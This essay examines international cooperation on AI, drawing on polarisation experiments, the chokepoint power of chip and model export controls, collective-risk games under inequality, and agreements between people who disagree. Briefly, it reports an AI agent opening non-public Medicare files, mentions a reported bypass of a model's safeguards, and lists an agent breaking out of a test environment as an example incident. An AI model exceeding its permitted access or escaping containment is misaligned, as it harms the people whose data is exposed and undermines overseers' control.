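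In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months around the 2020 election, some of them were shown about a third less material from like-minded sources. These users saw less uncivil language and somewhat more material from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. Meta employees worked on the study, though the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. In another experiment, researchers paid liberals to read sites such as Breitbart and conservatives to read sites such as Mother Jones, and found little sign of a backlash.

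The results differ partly because the experiments measured different things. Bail and colleagues measured opinions on policy, while the clearest effect in Levy's experiment was on feelings about the other party. A person can resent her opponents less without agreeing with them more. The effects are also so small that the experiments may not contradict each other. The 0.12-point shift among Republicans equals about 0.11 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

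People's expectations may also explain some of the variation. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) propose that political conversations reduce polarisation most when the other person's views don't match what people expect from that person's party. If they are right, meeting a Republican who wants strict AI rules could reduce polarisation more than reading 24 messages a day from predictable opponents. People can also cut connections they dislike, and a set of field experiments found that blocking accounts from the other party drives political sorting on Twitter (*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*).

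The wider evidence on digital media is less reassuring than the Facebook experiments. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most research linked heavier use to more polarisation, although the pattern varied between countries. Exposure to opposing views may not be the cause, since using a platform involves much more than that. The evidence is even thinner for international agreements. The experiments described here took place within the United States, between people who vote in the same elections, so they don't show how Indians would react to a month of exposure to Chinese opinion on AI.

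### The power to cut a link

Even if contact left people's opinions unchanged, links between countries would still affect the balance of power between their governments. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), arguing against the common view that because both sides lose when a link breaks, neither can easily use it against the other.

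They argue that a new bank or website gains most by joining the system that others already use, so connections concentrate in a few hubs. The companies that build these hubs usually want efficiency and profit, and may have no political purpose. But each hub is under some government's authority, and that government can make demands that other governments cannot.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways of using that authority. A state can obtain information from the traffic passing through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect", or shut others out, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which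 made it much harder for Iran to be paid for its oil.

A state that controls a hub can exploit it only if it also has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States was better placed to watch internet traffic than to deny other countries access to it. The advantage also may not last, because states that fear being cut off have a reason to build alternatives, even expensive ones, and each one that succeeds weakens the original hub.

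### Harm from abroad

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, give countries another way to affect one another. In 2026, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Even if nobody misused the files, an American company's system had reached them, and Australian voters had no say in how the company trained or supervised it.

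This kind of link creates a common problem but not an equal stake in solving it. Shared stakes encourage caution only when a developer bears some of the loss it causes. If patients in Australia bear most of the risk while the company in California pays for most of the prevention, the company has too little reason to be careful. Cross-border liability could shift some of the loss to the company, as could the threat of losing Australian customers. An incident may also push governments to act, but a new Australian law would bind an American developer only as far as Australia could enforce it.

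### Access to models

The US order that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 is a clear example of a chokepoint. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department order. It applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company's other models stayed available.

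National Law Review describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular AI model. Earlier controls focused on the chips and tools behind AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding weaknesses in software. LBC reports that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw and did not think it justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, adds that the company considered the government's response disproportionate. The government may have had information that it did not share, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the danger was serious enough to justify that response.

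The episode matters to other countries whatever the answer to that question. The order made no distinction between allies and rivals, so a hospital in Toronto would have lost the models as suddenly as a laboratory in Beijing. Governments that plan to run public services on a foreign model now have to allow for suddenly losing access to it. Few can afford to build a leading model of their own, so many may prefer an openly released one, which its developer cannot withdraw once people have copied it. Such models are also harder to govern, because nobody can fix or recall every copy if they turn out to be dangerous.

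### Chips in third countries

The November 2026 US rule on advanced AI chips used both effects that Farrell and Newman describe. Earlier rules restricted chip shipments to China, but Chinese companies could still rent access to the chips in data centres elsewhere. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the new rule mainly aims to stop this.

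A US rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation chips can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, citing TechCrunch. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites.

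The rule can also apply to chips that have already left the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the example of a foreign data centre that would need American permission if it started serving a restricted customer after installing its chips. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Control over those supplies gives the United States leverage over data centres abroad.

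The checks on customers create the panopticon. Suppliers must find out who ultimately owns the companies that rent computing power from a data centre. Katten notes that if a centre won't provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use. Private companies therefore collect information about who uses advanced computing around the world and keep records that American officials may want to see.

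American chip export controls are hardest on countries that are neither the United States nor its main rival. Most advanced chips now need a licence for export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials think traders there are more likely to divert them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, where approved buyers are exempt. In the other five countries, recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they file reports. A Malaysian company can therefore need a licence to import equipment that an American competitor next door can import without one.

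The rule does give these governments a reason to work with Washington. According to Asianet Newsable, officials reviewing an application will consider how well the destination country controls its own exports and how closely it cooperates on enforcement. Countries that tolerate evasion may face restrictions on what they sell to the United States. Around the time of the announcement, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Such disclosures could one day help verify compliance with an international agreement on AI.

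But obeying under threat is not cooperation, and the rule does not limit how much computing power American companies may use. China has no reason to see the rule as a step towards mutual restraint and has a strong incentive to develop its own chips, even though the two governments still discuss AI at summits.

### When links help

Links are most useful when both sides would lose by breaking them and neither could quickly replace what it lost. A country with no alternative supplier can complain about an order but has little to withhold in return. It could protect itself somewhat by buying from several suppliers, or by pooling its purchases with other countries so that suppliers have more reason to keep their business.

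Each side also has to see what the other is doing. Repeated dealings encourage restraint only if a broken promise becomes known before the next round. The favouritism that Romano and colleagues measured was associated with low expectations of foreigners. Shared records of incidents or of large purchases of computing power could raise those expectations if the facts are reassuring, but troubling facts would give a government good reason to stop trusting its partner.

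Contact between opposed groups seems to matter less than its supporters or critics suggest. In the best experiments, a month or more of exposure changed attitudes only slightly, and not always in the same direction. Bail and colleagues suggest that offline meetings or messages from ordinary people might work better than messages from politicians. Negotiators probably can't count on more communication between their publics to produce agreement on its own.

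The hardest condition to meet applies to whoever controls the hub. A threat to cut a link can support an agreement if the other side knows what it must do to keep access and believes that doing it will be enough. The November rule partly met the first requirement by publishing a limit, taking comments and allowing 90 days to comply. The June order gave users no such notice. Neither included a binding promise of continued access, and the affected governments had no vote on the terms. Until a country with a hub is willing to accept limits on its power to close it, other countries will have reason to treat dependence on the hub as a risk, even when they agree with that country's aims.

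## What does inequality do to cooperation against a shared danger?

A country that resents depending on another's chips or models may still face the same dangers as its supplier, such as an AI system that nobody can control. Economists study small-scale versions of this situation by giving some members of a group more money than others and observing whether the group pays enough to prevent a shared loss. Unequal groups often find this harder than equal ones, but only some of the reasons apply to AI.

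### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the collective-risk game, in which a group must pay a target sum or risk every member losing their remaining money. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they did not pay in, and the experimenters spend the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it holds less, a random draw decides whether all six lose what they have left.

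A player who pays €2 in every round covers a sixth of the target and ends with €20. The table compares that €20 with what a player could expect if nobody paid.

| Chance of losing everything | Expected money if nobody pays | Money if everyone pays a sixth | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10 per cent are easy to understand, since a group does better by taking the gamble. At 90 per cent, each player stood to end up with five times as much if the group succeeded, but half the groups still failed. As in the stag hunt, a player's contribution is wasted if the group falls short. Each player is also tempted to pay a little less than a sixth and leave the others to make up the difference.

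### Dividing the cost

Now suppose three players have €40 and three have €28. They still need €120, and if they fall short, they face a 60 per cent chance of losing everything. Each player wants as much money as possible on average and doesn't care what the others get.

| | Richer player (€40) | Poorer player (€28) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money with no deal | €16.00 | €11.20 |
| Money left after equal shares of €20 | €20.00 | €8.00 |
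| Money left after shares in proportion to wealth | €16.47 | €11.53 |

The poorer players refuse to pay equal shares, which would leave them €3.20 worse off than accepting the risk. If everyone pays about 59 per cent of what they have, richer and poorer players both gain, though by less than 50 cents each.

The most that a player will pay is her wealth multiplied by the risk, which is €24 for a richer player and €16.80 for a poorer one. Each pair of one richer and one poorer player must pay €40 and will pay at most €40.80, which leaves 80 cents to bargain over. If the same total wealth were divided equally, each player would have €34 and would accept an equal share of €20, because keeping €14 for certain is better than an expected €13.60. Inequality in this example rules out an equal split of the cost and leaves a narrow range of unequal ones, even though the group can afford to pay just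 as much.

The range of ways to divide the cost that everyone would accept widens as the risk grows. Once the risk passes about 71 per cent, the poorer players would accept even equal shares. Below about 59 per cent, no division is worth it to everyone.

Real people also care about fairness, so they may turn down a split that would benefit them or pay more than self-interest requires. Finding out which tendency is stronger requires experiments.

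### Pledges and early moves by the rich

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, ran the game with 240 students in Germany, at a 50 per cent risk. The computer set everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 a round from each player. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, leaving three with €28 and three with €40. Every group's account then held €36. Half of the groups of each type could also make non-binding pledges about their later payments, once before the fourth round and again after the seventh.

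| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups of each kind, luck could explain some of these differences. If inequality had no effect, equal groups would still beat unequal ones by three or more successes about one time in six. The evidence that pledges help unequal groups is slightly stronger, but it also falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

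If everyone had paid €2 a round from the fourth round on, a richer player would have ended with €26, compared with an expected €20 if nobody paid. A poorer player could expect €14 either way, and so had nothing to gain from this. The richer players could give the poorer ones a reason to pay by averaging €3 a round while the poorer ones averaged €1. In the eight unequal groups that succeeded, they did roughly that, and by the end rich and poor players had each paid about €20, including what the computer took at the start. In the twelve that failed, the richer players had paid €12.83 on average and the poorer ones €18.17.

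The groups were already diverging in the fourth round, the first in which players could choose how much to pay. Richer players paid an average of €3.17 in groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the rich players chose how much to pay, and those who chose to be generous may also have helped their groups in other ways.

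After the game, 90 per cent of the poorer players but only 62 per cent of the richer ones agreed that the rich should have paid more in the later rounds. Among the richer players, agreement was 75 per cent in successful groups and 53 per cent in failed ones, although the result of the game may have influenced their answers.

Most players kept their promises. In the last three rounds, unequal groups that could make pledges promised €32.60 on average and paid €31.80. Less formal messages can help too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about the game and its prospects, even when they came from different cultures. The messages had no effect on committed free riders, but they kept players who were more cooperative from giving up when their group fell behind.

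A group can also reach its target at the expense of its poorer members. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), the six players received between €20 and €60 each, and the poorer ones contributed more than their share. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) also found that the poor contributed disproportionately. The number of successful groups therefore doesn't show whether their members cooperated fairly.

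### Copying one's own kind

Students play for about an hour, while governments watch each other for decades and change course when they see what works elsewhere. Evolutionary models are meant to capture this slower process. Their players occasionally compare results and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) applies this approach to a collective-risk game between rich and poor countries. The model varies "homophily", the tendency of countries to copy only others in their own wealth class. Rich countries have more to lose, so more of them may contribute at first. If poor countries learn from everyone, some will copy the successful contributors, but if they learn only from one another, they may rarely see a contributor who is doing well. In an earlier model with a fixed risk, complete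 homophily could cause poor countries' contributions to collapse.

In Pacheco and Santos's model, the risk falls as countries succeed in dealing with it. The simulated world then spends most of its time at low risk, and most of the rich countries cooperate most of the time. This is encouraging, but it depends on the danger shrinking after partial success, as climate risk may do when emissions fall. Countries facing a weakest-link danger would not have the same encouragement, because partial success barely reduces it.

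Choosing partners similar to oneself can also help cooperation. Johnson and Smirnov (2018), in *Inequality as information*, model players who choose the partner whose past winnings are closest to their own and then always cooperate. This works because a player in the model who exploits others grows richer than her victims, so two players with similar winnings have probably behaved alike. The strategy can take over a population of players who never cooperate.

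Players in Johnson and Smirnov's model choose to deal with people like themselves, while in Pacheco and Santos's model they choose to learn from such people. Similar countries that form a club might therefore cooperate well with each other but have little influence on countries outside it. A country's income is also a much poorer guide to whether it keeps its promises than a player's winnings are in a simple game.

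### Not knowing where the danger begins

Players in Milinski's game know that €120 is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when the target is unknown in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They put 400 students in groups of ten, all equally wealthy, and had them buy chips to prevent a loss. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. In some groups, the experimenters spun a computerised wheel after the purchases to settle how many chips the group had needed, how large the loss was, or both.

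| What players knew | Chips needed | Loss per player | Average bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, but all twenty groups that faced uncertainty about the threshold suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four still had at least an 80 per cent chance of suffering it.

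The reason is that an uncertain threshold changes what one more chip is worth to the player who buys it. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips. The last fifteen cost the tenth player €6 and save her €15, so she buys them. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her, and she gets another 5 cents from the chip itself, but most of the chips she would need to buy cost €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Each player would like the others to buy it, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

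When players knew the threshold, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't know it, about four in five bought fewer. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others, averaging about 166 chips, and then bought fewer than half that number. Pledges may therefore have helped Tavoni's unequal groups partly because everyone could see when the group had contributed enough.

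Later experiments have confirmed the collapse in cooperation, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), though people still contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* (2018) models rich and poor players who don't know when losses will strike, and finds that contributing early works better than waiting to see what others do.

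Barrett and Dannenberg advise negotiators not to rely on fear of crossing the threshold. A treaty can change the incentives in other ways. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Once enough countries had joined, the others lost more from the restrictions than they could gain from free riding.

### Unequal ability to help

Countries also differ in how much good they can do with the money they have. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, combine both kinds of inequality in a repeated game without a target. Player *i* receives *e*ᵢ tokens in every round and contributes a fraction *x*ᵢ of them. The game multiplies her contribution by her productivity, *r*ᵢ, and divides the result equally among all *n* players. Her payoff for the round is

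*u*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σⱼ *r*ⱼ*e*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + (1 − *x*ᵢ) × *e*ᵢ

where the sum covers every player. The first term is her share of the public good, and the second is what she kept.

Let *δ* be the probability of another round. Everyone can go on contributing everything only if each player satisfies

*δ* × (1/*n*) × Σ *r*ⱼ*e*ⱼ ≥ (1 − *r*ᵢ/*n*) × *e*ᵢ

where the sum now leaves out player *i*. On the left is the future benefit she would lose if the others stopped contributing. On the right is what she gains by keeping her tokens in the present round.

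Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations in a two-player experiment. The last two columns of the table follow from the formulas.

| Treatment | Tokens | Productivities | Chance of another round needed | Largest possible joint gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 25% | 60 |
| Unequal wealth | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 75% | 60 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 37% | 60 |
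| Aligned | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 23% | 75 |
| Misaligned | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | No chance is high enough | 45 |

Unequal wealth alone makes cooperation much harder to sustain. But if one player is more productive, giving her more of the tokens makes cooperation easier to sustain than an equal split would. When the less productive player has more tokens, she gains 26.25 tokens by keeping everything, while the other player's cooperation is worth only 23.75 to her, so she would not cooperate even if another round were certain.

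In the experiment, 203 pairs played at least twenty rounds online, and the results broadly matched the predictions. Aligned pairs produced the largest gains, and cooperation soon broke down in misaligned ones. The formulas explain part of this difference, since an aligned pair has more to gain, but the players also behaved differently. In aligned pairs, most of the wealthier players matched the fraction that the other player gave, which meant giving three times as many tokens. In misaligned pairs, the wealthier player often matched only the number of tokens the other player gave.

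With the same productivities, however, full cooperation becomes impossible once the more productive player holds more than about 93 of the 100 tokens, because the other player then has too little to offer or withhold. The theory also excludes games in which payoffs jump once contributions reach a threshold, so it doesn't conflict with Tavoni's findings. It fits work whose benefits grow steadily, such as AI safety research, better than preventing a disaster that either happens or doesn't.

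### When hard times turn people inward

In all these games, the players' wealth affects what they can pay, but it may also affect whom they are willing to deal with. Stewart, McCarty and Bryson (2020), in *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, model two groups whose members choose whether to deal with their own group or with outsiders. Dealings with outsiders are more rewarding when they succeed but more likely to fail.

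In one version of the model, an interaction within the group always succeeds and is worth 0.5. An interaction with an outsider is worth 1 but succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.6. Five interactions within the group bring in 2.5, while five with outsiders bring in 3 on average, with a 32 per cent chance of 2 or less. Somebody with savings does better dealing with outsiders, but somebody who needs 2.5 to pay the rent does better staying with her own group. The model uses a smooth curve instead of a fixed threshold like the rent, but the reasoning is similar. As the economy declines, more people come close to the point where one failure would ruin them, and they keep to their own group. In a very bad economy, some go back to dealing with outsiders, because safe interactions no longer bring in enough and risky ones might.

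Rising inequality has the same effect even if average income doesn't change. In the simulations, the income gap between the richest tenth of the population and the rest widens, the poorer majority becomes cautious, and its habits spread to everyone.

The habits then persist after their cause is gone. Dealing with an outsider requires the outsider's consent, so it becomes less likely to succeed as more outsiders refuse. With the numbers above, it is worthwhile on average only if more than five in six outsiders are willing. Below that level, nobody gains by reaching out first, even after incomes recover, although everyone would be better off if all did so together. Stewart and colleagues conclude that a social safety net is worth having partly because it stops people from becoming so cautious, and that a population already stuck in this state may need a shock such as a war to get out of it.

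The model assumes that outsiders are riskier and more rewarding, and its two groups are equal in size and otherwise alike. The evidence from outside the model is a correlation in survey data from the 2008, 2012 and 2016 American presidential elections. In more unequal states, there was a wider gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one. Race and education were linked to that gap at least as strongly, and a correlation across states can't show that inequality caused it.

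### Games framed around AI

Only a few experiments mention AI, most of them from 2026. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose payoffs appeared earlier, most closely resembles the race between developers. It recruited 338 people online, 44 per cent of them from South Africa, and had them compete in pairs as technology companies. Reckless development moved a company forward one and a half steps instead of one, but also added to its risk of losing everything if it won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

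People were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. Their rivals' choices mattered more. In the main analyses, a rival's reckless choice nearly doubled the odds that a careful player who was level in the race would be reckless in the next round. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this depended on the method of analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need a fresh test. The players also did not share a danger, since each company's recklessness put only its own winnings at risk.

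Other researchers have had AI systems play these games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopt more extreme policies than people do in the same race. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), an experiment with language models in a collective-risk game, also reviews earlier work. In one earlier experiment, people who let artificial agents play for them reached the target more often. But when models wrote the strategies and players copied those with the highest payoffs, larger groups became selfish. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026), the players are people facing a fictional flood, and AI is used to persuade them.

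None of these experiments tests how rich and poor players respond to a shared danger from AI when they are unsure where the danger begins. An experiment that did would be closer to governments' situation.

### How far the results apply to AI

The main evidence comes from games that students and online volunteers played for small sums, under rules they all understood. The players did not answer to voters or fear an invasion. The results are therefore more useful for identifying obstacles to cooperation than for predicting how often governments will overcome them.

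Governments disagree about the danger itself, which is one obstacle to cooperation. In the worked example, a deal was only just possible because all six players believed that the risk was 60 per cent. If the richer players thought it was 50 per cent, they would pay at most €20 each. A poorer player would pay at most €16.80, so each pair would raise no more than €36.80 of the €40 it needs. The deal also fails if only the poorer players think the risk is 50 per cent. A modest disagreement can therefore prevent an agreement between groups that both take the danger seriously. The same disagreement would do no harm if both groups thought the risk was much higher, so evidence that raised everyone's estimates could help even if it didn't bring those estimates closer together.

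Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes uncontrollable, and Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that this kind of uncertainty hurts cooperation more than not knowing how much damage the system would do. Negotiators can agree on a visible limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model. But going slightly over that limit doesn't in itself cause a disaster, whereas a group in the experiment causes one by falling a single chip short of a known threshold. The limit would therefore need inspections and penalties to deter developers from exceeding it, as fear of disaster deters players in the experiment from contributing too little.

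The leading countries also have the most to lose from restraint. A country with no advanced developers gives up little by promising not to build superintelligence, while the United States or China would give up a possible lead over its main rival. In Hauser's terms, the leading countries resemble the aligned case when they are asked to fund safety research, because they have both the money and the expertise. When they are asked to slow down, they look more like the wealthy player in the misaligned case, who has the most to give and the strongest reason to keep it. The same two governments might therefore cooperate on research but fail to agree on a pause.

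Tavoni's study suggests that the leaders should move first, and the AI race experiment gives this some support, since participants responded to what their rivals did. However, a government that slows its developers can't be sure what its rival is doing in secret or whether it could catch up again, whereas a rich player who pays €4 in the fourth round knows exactly what she is giving up.

Poorer countries have a different worry, that an agreement on AI would make them lose access to it. Limits on open models or chip exports could do this, and a government whose schools and clinics are short of staff might consider it a serious loss. The worked example leaves very little room for such losses. If the deal also cost each poorer player more than 80 cents in lost opportunities, no division of the €120 would satisfy both sides. The richer players would then have to find a cheaper way to reduce the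 danger or a way to protect the poorer players' access. Transfers between real countries also raise other problems.

Poorer countries are also in a weaker position than the poorer players in these experiments. In the collective-risk game, every euro counts the same whoever contributes it, so the poorer players can block a deal by refusing to pay. But restraint by a country without large data centres cannot replace restraint by the United States or China. If the danger comes only from the leaders, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leaders could ignore everyone else's objections. Poorer countries gain influence where the leaders need their help, for example to stop chip smuggling or to inspect foreign-owned data centres. They would gain much more if dangerous systems became cheap enough to build or run almost anywhere.

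## Can people who disagree about AI still agree on rules for it?

People can support the same law for different reasons. A senator who fears that AI will escape human control and one who thinks it never could may both want developers to report accidents. Whether people can agree on a rule depends partly on what divides them. Evidence can settle a dispute about facts, but a dispute about values may require a bargain, and a dispute between political camps may require a different sponsor for the bill.

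### Facts, values and identity

Suppose a safety test costs $50 million and might prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. The test is worth its price if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 2,000. Of three legislators, Ana thinks it lowers the chance by 1 in 100, Ben by 1 in 1,000 and Carla by 1 in 10,000. Ben's estimate is a tenth of Ana's and ten times Carla's. He and Ana both support the test because their estimates are above 1 in 2,000, while Carla doesn't because hers is below it.

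Evidence could persuade Carla, since she disagrees with the others only about a fact. She would support the test without changing her estimate if its cost fell to $5 million. The three could also agree on a trigger, such as a rule making the test compulsory once a model reaches a set score for dangerous skills. If Carla is confident that no model will reach that score, she loses little by accepting the rule.

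Two legislators who agree on the facts about an AI system can still disagree about whether to allow it, and more evidence would not resolve that disagreement. For example, a hiring program might wrongly reject 100 applicants where human recruiters wrongly rejected 300, but 80 of the 100 are disabled, compared with 30 before. A legislator who wants as few mistakes as possible will allow the program, and one who puts the most disadvantaged people first will not. They could compromise by requiring a person to review every rejection of a disabled applicant, or each could concede the issues that matter more to the other.

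People sometimes judge a rule more by who proposes it than by its contents. A legislator may oppose a reporting duty when the other party proposes it and support the same text when her own party does. In that case, a co-sponsor from her party would help more than another study, and structured discussion in mixed groups may also help. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn against "sorting", in which people's opinions on many questions line up with their group. Sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who vouch for an idea that their own side usually rejects.

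These kinds of disagreement are hard to separate in practice. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 66 per cent of Democrats but only 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The question was about a fact, and people on different incomes gave similar answers, so the gap between the parties probably has more to do with how each party thinks about inequality than with who stands to lose. Identity may matter even more if AI causes economic hardship, because in Stewart and colleagues' model of polarisation, hardship drives people back to their own group.

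### Present harms and future risks

Researchers who want to make AI safer also disagree about which dangers to focus on. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers, who also wanted to restrain the industry, objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing.

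Bristow and colleagues describe the two stereotypes behind this quarrel as Ethics and Alignment. Ethics stands for people who worry about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, and Alignment for people who worry about losing control of powerful AI. They disagree about both facts and priorities. Alignment researchers generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build uncontrollable systems, while Ethics researchers think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Alignment researchers also try to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while Ethics researchers focus first on those who already bear most of the burdens.

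The communities also come from different academic disciplines and have often had little contact, so suspicion has grown between them. Some in Ethics regard talk of extinction as a distraction that suits AI companies, while some in Alignment compare work on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

But many researchers fit neither stereotype, and Bristow and colleagues find much common ground between the two camps. People in both think technology companies usually don't take their responsibilities seriously, that competition makes AI more dangerous, and that governments should regulate AI. They also support many of the same policies.

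### Agreement without a shared theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people support the same rule for different reasons, without resolving their deeper differences. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the example of laws that protect endangered species. Some supporters believe that people have duties to nature, some want stable ecosystems, and others hope that an obscure species will yield a medicine.

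The United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes, shows how people who disagree can still agree on rules. Some people urged the commission to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but its members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted it to set sentences by how well they deterred crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to crime rates. The commission stopped looking for a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past. It gave specific reasons when it departed from them.

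People also do the opposite, agreeing on a principle but not on how to apply it. Most people believe in racial equality but disagree about affirmative action. Legislators often require companies to take "reasonable" precautions because they can't agree on specific ones, and leave an agency to decide. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes people getting past a disagreement about an abstraction by moving to something more specific.

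Sunstein says one advantage of this approach is that the losers in a particular case "lose a decision, but not the world". Nobody has declared their beliefs wrong, so they may win next time. He admits that people can also agree on a bad rule. The Sentencing Commission, for instance, may have copied past prejudice by copying past sentences.

Sunstein was writing mainly about courts, although he thinks such agreements also occur in politics. The difference matters for AI because a legislature can leave a question open for years, unlike a judge, who has to decide the case.

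In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose incompletely theorized agreements between researchers concerned with AI's near-term problems and those concerned with its long-term ones. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem can't wait. For example, both groups might want scientists to be more careful about publishing AI research that others could misuse, but for different reasons. One group may be worried about criminals who exploit vulnerable people, and the other about the eventual open release of far more advanced systems. Stix and Maas see similar opportunities in rules on military AI, disinformation and the covert manipulation of people's behaviour.

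They also argue that experts have more influence on policy when they are united. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed ballistic missile defences agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to a 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably missed a chance to shape policy. These cases are weak evidence for the argument, since the treaty had many other causes.

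### A duty to report serious incidents

A bill might require AI developers to tell a public agency within three days when their systems cause a death, a serious injury or more than $1 million of damage. A legislator concerned with present harms might support it because victims can't seek redress for a failure that nobody has told them about. A legislator concerned with future risks might want the reports as early warnings of more serious harms. A free-market legislator might dislike licences and inspections but support the bill because customers and insurers can't judge a product whose failures are secret. All three can vote for it without settling which of them is right about AI.

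Their reasons start to matter when the agency has to decide what else the law covers.

| Incident | Present harms | Future risks | Free market |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a patient dies | Report | Report | Report |
| An AI agent breaks out of a company's test environment but does no damage | Little interest | Report | Keep confidential |
| A hiring program wrongly rejects thousands of women | Report | Little interest | Leave to the courts |

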